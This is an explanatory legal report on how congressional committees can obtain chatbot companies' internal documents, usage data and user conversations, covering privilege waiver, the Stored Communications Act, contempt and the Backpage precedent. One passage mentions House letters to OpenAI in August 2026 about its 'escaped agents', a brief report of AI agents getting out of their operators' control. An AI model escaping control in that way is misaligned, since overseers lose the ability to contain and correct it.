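Nondisclosure agreements can still discourage people from talking to Congress. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, testified to Senator Hawley's subcommittee in 2025. In *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026), Hawley accused Meta of trying to silence her through arbitration, a private alternative to court. In a letter to Zuckerberg, he warned that the subcommittee was investigating whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry (Senator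 Hawley's office, 2026).

Courts often issue protective orders, which restrict how parties to a lawsuit may use documents they receive from the other side. An order in the Raine family's case against OpenAI might stop the family's lawyers from passing OpenAI's documents to a senator, but it would not normally prevent OpenAI from giving Congress its own files. In 1998, a House committee got thousands of tobacco industry documents from the companies and put them online, although a court had barred their public release.

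### The tobacco documents

The tobacco case is the best precedent for a fight over internal research. In 1994 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the major cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. Reilly's *Privilege claims for the "Bliley" documents* reports that the companies withheld more than 200,000 documents as privileged. The judge appointed a special master to examine these claims. The master reviewed less than 2 percent of the documents and recommended releasing about 39,000 that the master considered either not privileged or covered by the crime-fraud exception.

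The House Commerce Committee was meanwhile considering a national settlement that would limit the companies' liability. The Spokesman-Review described its chairman, Thomas Bliley of Virginia, as one of tobacco's staunchest allies. Even so, he argued that Congress and the public needed the information before lawmakers acted, as CancerNetwork reported. Two federal judges, Gladys Kessler (2002), in *United States v. Philip Morris Inc*, and James Gwin (1999), in *Iron Workers Local Union No. 17 Insurance Fund v. Philip Morris, Inc*, later set out what happened:

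- **13 November 1997:** Bliley asked the companies for 864 documents that the special master had already reviewed. They refused.
- **4 December 1997:** He subpoenaed the documents. Philip Morris produced them the next day, and the committee published them two weeks later.
- **19 February 1998:** He subpoenaed the larger set. The companies asked him to wait for their appeals, and he apparently agreed.
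- **6 April 1998:** The Supreme Court refused to help the companies. Bliley rejected their privilege claims, threatened them with contempt, and promised a "confidential review" to decide what was suitable for release. They delivered about 37,000 documents that day. The other 2,000 belonged to British companies that he had not subpoenaed.
- **22 April 1998:** The committee posted nearly all of the documents on the internet.

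So the confidential review lasted 16 days. The committee held back about 400 documents at first, but later released those too.

Some of the papers showed why lawmakers wanted to see documents that tobacco companies claimed were privileged. The Associated Press reported on a 1969 memo to R.J. Reynolds's legal department about research reports that might hurt the company in lawsuits. The research director wrote that, if necessary, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". Nothing presented in court that day suggested that the company had done so.

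### How a company can lose its privilege

Other people suing the tobacco companies then wanted to use the documents. They argued that the companies had given up, or "waived", the privilege by handing the documents to Congress.

Anyone who voluntarily shares a privileged document with an outsider normally waives the privilege. Reilly cites two cases in which companies lost it by cooperating with federal agencies. A company that discloses a document under compulsion can keep the privilege if it first made reasonable efforts to resist. This gives OpenAI and Character.AI a good reason to prefer a subpoena to a letter. If either company voluntarily sent Hawley a privileged memo, the families suing it could ask a court for the same memo.

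The tobacco companies had received subpoenas, but judges disagreed about whether they had resisted hard enough to keep their privilege. In May 1998 a state judge in Seattle ruled that they had taken all reasonable steps and that their production was "not voluntary", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (1998). Judges Gwin and Kessler both ruled that the companies had waived privilege, noting that they had barely argued the merits of their claims to Chairman Bliley, had not asked for a hearing, and had sent lists of the privileged documents only after he ruled against them. Gwin wrote that a company must generally risk contempt. Kessler did not require that, but she wanted a serious effort before the chairman ruled.

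In a footnote, Kessler listed four rulings that agreed with hers, including Gwin's, and nine that did not. She found the opposing decisions too brief or unpersuasive. Both judges had another reason for finding a waiver, because when the companies settled with Minnesota, they agreed to a process for releasing the documents.

With the courts so divided, a chatbot company should do everything that Kessler found missing:

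1. Before the deadline, send a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it without revealing the advice.
2. Explain in a legal memorandum why each claim is valid.
3. Ask to meet the chair and other members, and request a hearing.
4. Get a written decision from the chair, then ask the full committee to rule.
5. If the committee insists, state that the company is producing the documents under compulsion and ask it to keep them confidential.

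A company can also risk waiving privilege by answering questions. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes a dispute over why OpenAI had deleted datasets of pirated books. OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by giving a reason, and the court granted their motion in part. In the Meta case, Williams refused to find a waiver based on executives' general public statements because the statements had not revealed any particular legal advice. A company answering Hawley's item 5, on how it weighed engagement against safety, should therefore describe its decisions without disclosing its lawyers' advice.

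The five companies that received the September letters also need to be careful about working together. Bopp and Lay (2013) describe four companies whose lawyers had shared information about a congressional investigation. The committee's subpoenas covered records of those communications, and two companies wanted to hand them over. The other two objected that one company's release would waive the privilege for all of them.

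### The usual compromises

Committees and companies usually settle these disputes by negotiation. Crowell & Moring mention narrower requests, written answers, summaries, redactions and private review of sensitive material. A deal over the records in Hawley's August letter might combine several of these:

- **Staged production.** Meta could send the final versions of its chatbot rules within two weeks, the drafts a month later, and the incident logs after that.
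- **Redaction.** It could black out legal advice in the drafts and anything in the incident logs that identifies a user, since privacy laws may restrict what it can disclose.
- **Viewing without copies.** Committee staff could read the classifier specifications at the office of Meta's lawyers and take notes, but not photographs.
- **Staff briefings.** An engineer could explain how the filters work and where they fail.

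Each of these has a drawback for the committee. A company that chooses the order in which it produces records can send harmless ones first and hope that the committee loses interest, so staff should set the order. Reading a specification in a lawyer's office is of little use to someone who can't understand it, so the committee should insist on bringing a technical expert. A briefing may leave no written record. It is also risky for the company, because a judge found that the company in the auditor case had waived the privilege just by telling an outsider what its memos contained.

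A committee must take redactions and privilege logs partly on trust, since it cannot see what the company has removed. Whistleblowers can help it check them. In March 2026 Grassley and colleagues sent Meta a list of document titles they had obtained from whistleblowers and asked for all records that "either match or previously matched" those names. The request would still cover a file that had been renamed, and if Meta provided a privilege log, the senators could compare it with their list.

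## Can Congress obtain usage data and users' conversations?

Congress can get totals and averages on how people use a chatbot, and probably records about individual accounts. Users' conversations are much harder to obtain, because a 1986 privacy law may forbid companies from handing them over, even in response to a subpoena.

| Kind of data | Example | Can a company provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures | How many users are under 18 and how long they spend chatting | Yes, even in reply to a letter |
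| Account records | One user's birth date, plan and login times | Probably, though the company may insist on a subpoena |
| Content | What one user typed and what the chatbot replied | Probably only with the user's consent |

### What items 9 to 13 would reveal

Hawley asked only for aggregate figures in items 9 to 13 of his September 2025 annex, so the companies had little reason to refuse on privacy grounds. But they could have answered all five accurately without revealing how many children use chatbots heavily.

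Items 9 and 10 cover the number of users on each type of plan, both overall and for users under 18. Hawley did not define "user", so a company could count everyone who had ever registered or only people who had used the product in the past month. Someone with two accounts might count twice, and a family sharing one account might count once. The breakdown by plan also suits ChatGPT, which has free and paid versions, better than Meta's chatbot, which is part of Instagram and WhatsApp.

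Items 11 and 12 cover the average hours spent on "your platform" by all users and by users under 18. For Meta or Snap, that phrase could include time spent watching videos or messaging friends. A company also has to decide whether to count time when a chat is open but nobody is typing.

The split between day and night is useful, but readers need a benchmark to interpret it. The hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. make up 37.5% of the day. If minors did close to that share of their chatting in those hours, many of them would be losing sleep.

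The main problem is that Hawley asked for averages. In an invented example, a million minors use a chatbot every day. Of these, 900,000 use it for 10 minutes and 100,000 use it for four hours. The mean is

(900,000 × 10 + 100,000 × 240) ÷ 1,000,000 = 33 minutes a day.

None of these minors uses the chatbot for the mean of 33 minutes. The heavy users account for 73% of the total time, and a senator who saw only this moderate-sounding mean would not know they existed.

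Even a full breakdown of one day's use would leave out something important. If the same 100,000 minors come back for four hours every day, they may well be dependent on the chatbot. If it is a different 100,000 each day, every minor might simply have one long session every ten days. A committee could tell these cases apart by asking for:

- the median daily use among minors, and the 95th percentile, which is the level that only 5% of them exceed (10 minutes and four hours in the example)
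- the number of minors who used the chatbot for more than two hours on at least ten days in a month
- the number who chatted for more than 30 minutes after 10 p.m. on at least ten nights in a month
- the share of minors' total chatting time that comes from the heaviest 10% of users

A company could calculate all of these without giving Congress a single name.

Item 13, on users who change their birth dates, covers only changes made within an hour. It misses a child who tries again the next day or who opens a new account with a false date.

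### Three ways to count minors

Items 10 and 12 depend on knowing who is under 18, which a company can estimate in several ways. Declared age comes from the birth date a user enters. Predicted age is software's guess based on signals such as the time of day a user is active. Verified age comes from a check of an identity document or a selfie.

In another invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 million of them are really under 18:

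- **Declared age.** If 40% of the minors claim to be adults, the company counts 6 million minors.
- **Predicted age.** If the software spots 90% of the minors but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, the company counts 9 million plus 4.5 million, or 13.5 million.
- **Prediction followed by verification.** If 3 million of the misjudged adults then prove their age, the count falls to 10.5 million. That looks almost exactly right, but it includes 1.5 million adults and leaves out a million minors.

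The companies were changing how they identify minors around the time of Hawley's letters. In April 2025 Meta said it was testing AI to find teenagers who had given adult birth dates on Instagram. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building age prediction for ChatGPT and would treat users as minors when unsure of their age, which protects children but inflates the count of minors. It began the wider rollout in January 2026 and let adults correct mistakes by verifying their age. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 and introduced its own age checks, so the company has mistaken any minor who still has such chats for an adult.

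Answers to item 10 in October 2025 would probably have relied mostly on the ages users declared. If a committee asks again in 2027, the reported number of minors on ChatGPT could jump even if no more children are using it. The committee should ask for a separate count under each method of determining age, and for the error rates.

### What the Stored Communications Act protects

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what certain companies may disclose about their customers. It covers "electronic communication services", such as email, and "remote computing services", such as cloud storage, which store or process data for the public.

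Section 2702 of the Act bars these companies from knowingly disclosing the contents of a communication to "any person or entity" and from disclosing other customer records, such as names and login times, to "any governmental entity". None of the section's exceptions mentions Congress. The exceptions for content include the consent of the sender or recipient, some emergencies that threaten someone's life, and reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. Law enforcement can also compel disclosure, usually with a warrant.

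"Contents" includes any information about the substance of a communication. A chat title such as "Ways to hide self-harm" would probably count, and so might an entry in an incident log saying that a particular user had discussed suicide. Removing the user's name might not change that, because the Act has no exception for anonymous content. But a company may analyze the conversations itself and give a committee the totals, which don't reveal what any one person said.

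### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that federal communications privacy law covers chatbot conversations. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that people exchange with websites as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. A chatbot prompt is much like a search query, and Pfefferkorn thinks the chatbot's reply also counts as contents.

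Federal investigators have acted as if they agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which agents knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who typed that prompt. Their application cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent who wrote it may have copied a template.

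The opposing argument is that a chatbot company takes part in the conversation rather than carrying a message to someone else. Google delivers the email a person sends to a friend through Gmail, but OpenAI's own model answers a person who writes to ChatGPT, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the law does not cover records that the government seeks from someone who took part in the communication. The rules for remote computing services are also written for providers that have no permission to use customers' data for other purposes, and many chatbot companies train their models on conversations.

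Pfefferkorn has the better argument, since people confide in chatbots at least as freely as by email. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act likely covers many chatbots. Until courts settle the question, a cautious company will assume the Act covers its chatbot. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

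### Does the Act bind Congress?

The Act probably doesn't stop companies from giving Congress account records. It defines a governmental entity as "a department or agency of the United States" or of a state. *House opposition to RNC motion to quash Salesforce subpoena* (2022), filed by the House Select Committee investigating the Capitol attack, argues that this definition leaves out Congress and notes that the committee's opponent, the Republican National Committee (RNC), agreed.

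A company could therefore give a committee someone's login times without breaking the Act, even if the committee had only sent a letter. It might still wait for a subpoena to avoid angering customers or breaking its own privacy policy. According to Just Security's *Congress' Access to Individuals' Private Communications*, the Senate Intelligence Committee subpoenaed such records from several providers during its inquiry into Russian election interference, and none objected. The FBI, by contrast, needs a court order for many of the same records.

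Conversations are harder to obtain than usage data. Just Security argues that the Act's ban on disclosing content to "any person or entity" plainly covers disclosure to Congress. On that reading, a committee has almost no way to get conversations without consent. Only a "governmental entity" can use the Act's procedures to compel disclosure, and Congress doesn't count as one. It can't ask a judge for a warrant either.

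Cooper's law review article *Congressional Surveillance* finds the wording less clear. The Act borrows its definition of "person" from an older wiretapping law, whose drafters meant to leave out government bodies themselves. Congress added "entity" in 1986, apparently so that people could sue those bodies for illegal surveillance. Cooper also points out that when Congress limits its own access to information, it usually says so explicitly, as it did for tax returns.

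Both sides cite the Email Privacy Act, a bill the House has passed several times but that has never become law. It would state that nothing in the Stored Communications Act limits Congress's power to compel disclosure, including disclosure of content. Cooper argues that the bill shows what Congress is likely to do if it updates the law. Just Security takes it as a sign that lawmakers know the current text does not exempt them.

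Just Security's reading is more convincing, because "entity" is a very broad word and Congress used the narrower "governmental entity" in the same section. Cooper's argument is still strong enough that a committee could try it in court.

Even if the committee won, it would still have to address the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location data from a phone company. A federal appeals court had already required a warrant for emails. According to Co-Equal's *Congressional Subpoenas for Telecommunications Records*, no court has decided whether the *Carpenter* rule applies to Congress.

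*Hearst v. Black* (1936) would be a concern for a committee that wanted every user's chats. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington condemned a demand for all the telegrams handled by the city's telegraph companies over seven months. Hawley's item 14, read literally, would cover a comparable mass of private messages.

### The Republican Party's emails

A House committee tested some of these limits in February 2022, when it subpoenaed Salesforce. The RNC and the Trump campaign had used the company's software to send hundreds of emails between the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. The committee suspected that Republican emails claiming the election was stolen had helped cause the attack. It wanted to know how many people had opened each email and clicked on its links, and who had logged in to the software. It also asked for Salesforce's analyses and its correspondence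 with the RNC and the campaign.

Salesforce told the RNC about the subpoena the next day, and the RNC sued. The committee then clarified that it did not want donors' names, email addresses or giving histories, or any content that the Stored Communications Act protects.

Kelly (2022), in *Republican National Committee v. Pelosi*, ruled for the House on 1 May. He dismissed the claims against the committee and its members because the Constitution protects them from such lawsuits, but he let the RNC pursue Salesforce. On the main questions he held that:

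- **Privacy.** The subpoena did not violate the Fourth Amendment. It covered only a few months, and Salesforce would not be handing over personal information about supporters.
- **Association.** The RNC had a First Amendment interest in keeping its strategy confidential, especially from a committee dominated by the rival party. But open rates and the internal names of email campaigns revealed only a little of that strategy, and the committee's need for them was greater.
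- **Stored Communications Act.** He did not have to interpret the Act, because the committee had given up any claim to content.

Kelly wrote that the First Amendment issue "would have presented a much different question" if the committee had not narrowed its demands.

The RNC appealed, and on 25 May 2022 the D.C. Circuit, in *Republican National Committee v. Nancy Pelosi*, barred Salesforce from releasing the records while the case continued. The House committee had called the material "key information", but on 2 September it withdrew the subpoena and promised not to renew it. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated Kelly's judgment, citing "important and unsettled constitutional questions". Other judges may find Kelly's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

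A committee investigating chatbots should still narrow its demands in the same way. Figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT are less sensitive than a political party's click rates, but a named person's conversations about politics, religion or sex would be far more sensitive than either. That person could try to sue the company, but would need to do so before it complied because, as Kelly noted, a court cannot order Congress to return documents once it has them.

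### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of conversations, though to private parties rather than Congress. The *New York Times*, other news organizations and authors are suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to see how ChatGPT uses their work. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, OpenAI first proposed a sample of 20 million conversations, then tried to provide only those that contained search terms related to the plaintiffs' work.

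Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. Stein found that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because users had chosen to share their words with OpenAI. He also relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the remaining data.

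A committee could cite this decision to argue that producing large samples is feasible and that privacy concerns don't always prevent disclosure. But Stein did not decide whether the Stored Communications Act lets a company give the contents of conversations to Congress. A judge can also punish a plaintiff's lawyer who leaks a conversation, but the Constitution would protect a senator who read one aloud at a hearing.

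Removing names may not be enough, either. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share of the 20 million conversations did, there would be 10,000 of them, and some would probably include details that a classmate or relative could recognize. It would be safer for OpenAI to draw the sample, let independent experts check its work under strict confidentiality, and send Congress only the results.

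Courts may be more protective when someone seeks one identifiable person's chats. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a case where a lender subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and uploads of a man representing himself, along with ChatGPT's replies. The judge blocked the subpoena because the man had used ChatGPT to prepare his case.

### The president's chats with Grok

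A committee can avoid much of this by asking the user instead of the company. On 30 October 2026, Raskin and Robert Garcia released a letter asking President Trump to preserve his official conversations with Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and requesting a briefing by 11 November. They were investigating whether Grok, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had influenced White House policy. *Time* had reported that Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Musk in December 2025, asking Grok about his presidency and legacy.

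The letter asking Trump to preserve Grok AI chats was a request from two ranking members and had no legal force, although Cortellessa (2026) called it a demand in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*. The Stored Communications Act was not an obstacle, because it restricts service providers, not people who share their own chats.

If Raskin and Garcia become chairs in January, they could subpoena xAI for the same conversations. xAI could argue that the Act forbids it to comply, and Trump could sue to block the subpoena, as he did in 2019 when House committees subpoenaed his banks and accountants. If the subpoena covered Trump's personal chats, a court would also have to apply the stricter considerations from *Mazars*.

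## What happens when a company refuses?

A company can ignore a letter from Congress without breaking the law. If it ignores a subpoena, it may face prosecution or a lawsuit, but a committee can't start either on its own. In past disputes, some companies gave in when Congress threatened them with contempt. One that fought in court held out for more than a year.

### Refusing a letter

The consequences of refusing a request made by letter are political, as Gibson Dunn notes. Lawmakers can criticize the company in public, hold a hearing without it, and cite its refusal as a reason for a subpoena or a stricter law.

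Morrison Foerster told companies after the November 2026 election that declining to engage is "rarely a sound strategy", because their replies to informal requests will shape the record later. The firm advises companies on such replies, so it has an interest in saying this. But the advice makes sense when some of the people writing letters are about to gain subpoena power.

A partial reply is often a company's best tactic. It requires little of the company, and senators who are unsure about a subpoena may want to give more time to a company that seems cooperative.

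### When an answer is a crime

Lying is much riskier than refusing. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement that could influence a congressional investigation (18 U.S.C. 1001). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law applies even if the person was not under oath and had not been subpoenaed. In 2018 Michael Cohen, President Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying about a proposed Moscow tower in a letter to two congressional committees.

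Suppose a chatbot company has a report showing that some teenagers became dependent on its product. If a senator's letter asks about such research, the company can reply that it doesn't discuss internal studies. But an executive who has read the report and writes that no such study exists could be committing a crime. An answer that is true but incomplete is much harder to prosecute, and many of the questions senators sent in 2025 would allow one.

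A second law, 18 U.S.C. 1505, makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct a congressional inquiry. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the definition includes making misleading statements and hiding, altering or destroying documents. Openly declining a voluntary request should not violate the law, but deleting the dependency report after the letter arrived, to hide it from the committee, probably would.

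These laws probably do not cover replies to members who write on their own behalf. Section 1001 applies to an "investigation or review" under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", if it is consistent with the chamber's rules. The other words in that list refer to official bodies, so a senator's own office probably does not count as an "office of the Congress", though a prosecutor might argue that it does. Section 1505 is clearer, because it protects only inquiries by a chamber or a committee.

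In August 2026, OpenAI received two letters about its escaped agents, both signed by Delia Ramirez. In the first, she and the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing, where a lie could have been a crime. The second came from 29 House Democrats without committee authority, and the same lie in reply to it probably would not have been a crime. It could still have broken other laws if OpenAI had used it to deceive customers or investors.

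Hawley's chatbot letters of August and September 2025 should fall under section 1001, because he signed them as chairman of the investigating subcommittee. It is less certain that Cassidy's letters do. The HELP Committee's rules require a vote to authorize an investigation, so without a vote a defendant could argue that the inquiry was not consistent with the rules. A prosecutor could answer that the letters were part of a "review".

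Congress can recommend a prosecution under either law, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring one. Prosecutors generally have five years to do so. A false answer given in October 2025 could therefore lead to charges as late as October 2030, under a different president.

### From an objection to a floor vote

Suppose a Senate committee subpoenas Mark Zuckerberg for every draft of Meta's chatbot rules. By the deadline, Meta's lawyers send only the final versions and a letter objecting to handing over the earlier drafts. The committee's chair rules on the objections and sets a new deadline. If Meta still refuses, the committee votes on whether to take the dispute to the full Senate. If it does, senators vote on whether to refer Zuckerberg for prosecution, authorize a lawsuit, or do both.

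The company and Congress can keep negotiating throughout, and most of the pressure comes from the upcoming vote. For example, during an investigation of the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, Congress received disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

The final vote on a contempt resolution is harder to win in the Senate than in the House, where a simple majority is enough. Senators can filibuster the resolution, so in practice it may need 60 votes, and Democrats will have about 54 seats in January. A Senate committee that plans to enforce its subpoena therefore needs Republican support, even if its rules let the chair issue the subpoena alone.

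### Criminal contempt

Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who "willfully" fails to comply with a valid congressional subpoena commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine and between one month and one year in prison. Prosecutors must also show that the subpoena passed the tests of legislative purpose, jurisdiction and pertinence.

Under 2 U.S.C. 194, the US attorney has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury once the House or Senate has certified the facts. The Justice Department has long maintained that it can decline. It often does, although most well-known examples involve government officials rather than companies.

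The Senate rarely votes to hold anyone in criminal contempt. In September 2024 it voted unanimously to do so against Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the bankrupt hospital operator Steward Health Care. According to Gibson Dunn, that was its first such vote since 1971.

A conviction also may not produce the records, because its purpose is to punish. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defied a subpoena from the House committee investigating the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he served four months in prison in 2024, but by then the committee had closed without getting his testimony.

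Bannon's case also raised the question of what "willfully" means. He argued that he had relied on his lawyer's advice that executive privilege protected his testimony, as NPR's *Supreme Court clears the way for Bannon contempt case to be dismissed* (2026) explains. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that defense and upheld his conviction. It followed its own 1961 decision in *Licavoli v. United States*, which treats a deliberate refusal as willful even if a lawyer advised it.

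The Supreme Court might have changed that rule. In February 2026, while Bannon's appeal was before the justices, the Justice Department moved to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Moves to Void Bannon's Contempt of Congress Conviction* (2026) pointed out that dismissal could keep the Court from weakening the contempt law.

In April the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling in the Bannon contempt case without deciding what "willfully" means. It sent the case back for further consideration "in light of the pending motion to dismiss", according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court vacates Bannon contempt ruling, remands for DOJ dismissal*.

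On 26 August, the trial judge, Carl Nichols, refused to dismiss the case because prosecutors had not properly explained their motives, but he let them try again (ABC News' *Judge declines to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal contempt conviction* (2026)). They did so on 5 November. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026) quotes the Justice Department as saying that defending the conviction was "inconsistent with this Administration's enforcement priorities". As of early December, Nichols does not appear to have ruled on the new motion.

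*Licavoli* still binds trial judges in Washington. A chatbot executive who withheld records on a lawyer's honest advice could be convicted there if the advice was wrong. This risk gives executives a personal reason to settle, especially when their objection is weak. The Supreme Court could adopt a more lenient rule.

The Justice Department's reasons for dropping Bannon's case don't apply to a technology company. Bannon was a former presidential adviser who claimed executive privilege, which a company can't claim for its own safety research. But Democrats would still need the Trump administration to prosecute any company executive they hold in contempt in 2027. If it declines, the five-year statute of limitations would leave time for the next administration to reconsider.

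### Civil enforcement

A committee that wants documents more than punishment would usually do better to sue. If the company defies a judge's order to comply, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines or jail until it obeys. The Justice Department plays no part in the decision to sue.

The Senate can sue to enforce a subpoena under 28 U.S.C. 1365. The full Senate must first authorize the lawsuit, which is then filed in the federal district court in Washington.

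First, it covers subpoenas to "any natural person", which means a human being and not a corporation. A Senate committee that wants OpenAI's records should therefore address its subpoena to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or another officer who controls them.

The judge can enforce the subpoena or decline to, but cannot rewrite it. The Senate can ask the judge to enforce only some of the requests, so a committee could drop a catch-all like item 14 of Hawley's annex before going to court.

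The House has no statute authorizing it to sue to enforce its subpoenas, but its committees have sued with approval from the full House or from the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, which consists of five House leaders, three of them from the majority party. District judges have allowed these lawsuits, but the appeals court in Washington has not fully settled whether the House can bring them.

The uncertainty comes from the House Judiciary Committee's attempt to question Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. The committee subpoenaed him in April 2019 and then sued. In August 2020 the full appeals court held that the House had standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring a case. Three judges of the same court then ruled against the House because no law gave it a right to sue. The full court agreed to review that ruling, but vacated it after McGahn settled in May 2021 and gave a private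 interview. A chatbot company would probably also argue that the House has no right to sue, and might delay a case by a year or more even if it lost.

### Arrest by the House or Senate

Each chamber can also arrest people who obstruct its work, a power known as inherent contempt. The chamber votes to send its sergeant at arms to bring in the witness, holds a hearing, and can detain the witness until the records are produced, though not beyond the end of that Congress. The Senate used this power against Mally Daugherty, the banker in *McGrain*.

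According to Gibson Dunn, neither chamber has used its inherent contempt power since 1935. That year the Supreme Court ruled against William MacCracken, a lawyer the Senate had punished after clients removed subpoenaed papers from his office. The Court held that the Senate could punish him even though the obstruction was over.

The power fell out of use because senators would have to spend days holding what amounts to a trial, and voters would see politicians jailing a critic or a business leader. Prosecutors and courts can enforce subpoenas with less embarrassment. But the threat of arrest can still work. Senator Sam Ervin used it during the Watergate investigation to get testimony from White House aides.

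### Why a company usually can't sue first

A company generally can't sue to block a congressional subpoena before Congress votes on contempt. In *Eastland*, a 1975 case about a nonprofit's bank records, the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their subpoenas. A company that thinks a subpoena is invalid has to refuse it, then raise its objections as a defense if Congress sues or prosecutors bring charges.

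An exception applies when Congress seeks someone's records from a third party. The owner can't refuse to hand over records it doesn't hold, so courts have let it sue the holder instead. Trump did this in *Mazars*, and the Republican National Committee did it when a House committee subpoenaed Salesforce.

If a committee subpoenaed an outside firm for its red-team reports, the chatbot company might be able to sue to block the subpoena, but it would need to do so before the firm complied. A committee that wants to avoid such a lawsuit should subpoena the chatbot company itself.

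Gibson Dunn says a company could also argue that a subpoena with no legitimate legislative purpose isn't a legislative act and so gets no protection. The firm concedes that nobody has won on lack of legislative purpose in nearly 150 years. A chatbot company would be unlikely to win on it now, because several chatbot bills are before Congress.

The bar on lawsuits gives Congress a lot of leverage. A company with a strong objection may still hand over its records to avoid the publicity of a contempt vote or the risk to its chief executive. This is one reason courts have decided so few of these questions.

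### The Backpage case

The best guide to a fight over chatbot records is the Senate's case against Backpage.com, a classified advertising site with a section for "adult" services. In April 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that Blumenthal may soon chair, asked Backpage how it screened out ads for sex trafficking, including child sex trafficking. Like the Meta inquiry, the Backpage inquiry concerned a company's internal rules for harmful content.

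*Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (Collyer, 2016) describes the early stages of Backpage's refusal. The company sent its general counsel to an interview in June 2015, but she left several important questions unanswered, and the company ignored the follow-up letter. On 7 July the subcommittee subpoenaed 41 categories of documents. Backpage objected that the subpoena was too broad and violated the First Amendment. In August its lawyer asked the subcommittee to take the dispute to court, which Backpage could not easily do itself.

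On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew the subpoena and sent a narrower one to Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive. It excluded information about users and had eight categories, three of which Ferrer could answer with figures alone. He still objected, arguing that the subpoena exceeded the subcommittee's authority, violated the First Amendment and covered irrelevant material.

The subcommittee rejected his objections in a written ruling on 3 November. Ten days later Backpage produced more than 16,800 pages, but about 97% of them were the company's replies to law enforcement subpoenas, full of repeated ads and photographs. Backpage had more than five million other pages of this material, and the subcommittee told it to stop sending them.

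Backpage had produced 65 pages on the three most important requests, which concerned how it reviewed ads and accounts, and 21 of those pages were already public. A committee should therefore judge a company's response by what it has provided on each request rather than by the total number of pages.

Ferrer also failed to appear at a hearing on 19 November. On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him over those three requests. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2016) filed its application with the court on 29 March.

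Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the subcommittee on 5 August and gave Ferrer ten days to comply. She found an obvious legislative purpose, since Congress had passed a law that encouraged websites to police themselves and wanted to know whether it worked. Ferrer quoted politicians who had attacked Backpage, but Collyer refused to examine their motives.

She also rejected his claim that the First Amendment excused him from even searching for documents. Backpage had argued that it had no written policies on its current practices, and that finding out how it moderated ads would mean reading hundreds of employees' emails. "So be it", she wrote. If a chatbot company avoids writing down its safety rules, senators could likewise end up reading its staff's messages.

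Ferrer asked three courts to put the order on hold. The Supreme Court refused on 13 September 2016, and that day he produced some 110,000 pages. In late November he handed over the rest of the documents that he agreed were not privileged.

He had more success withholding the documents he claimed were privileged. He first claimed privilege in court on 13 September, which Collyer ruled was too late, but the appeals court let him withhold those documents while he appealed. The subcommittee finished its investigation without them. It held its last hearing on 10 January 2017, published its report and closed the investigation. The hearing record, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking* (2017), includes the report.

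Ferrer continued his appeal to get the documents back or at least stop the Senate from publishing more of them. Tatel (2017), in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, wrote for a unanimous appeals court that courts could order neither. Courts can make a federal agency return documents, but the separation of powers, including the Speech or Debate Clause, prevents them from doing the same to a congressional committee. Since the court could no longer help Ferrer, it dismissed the case as moot on 16 May 2017 and vacated Collyer's rulings.

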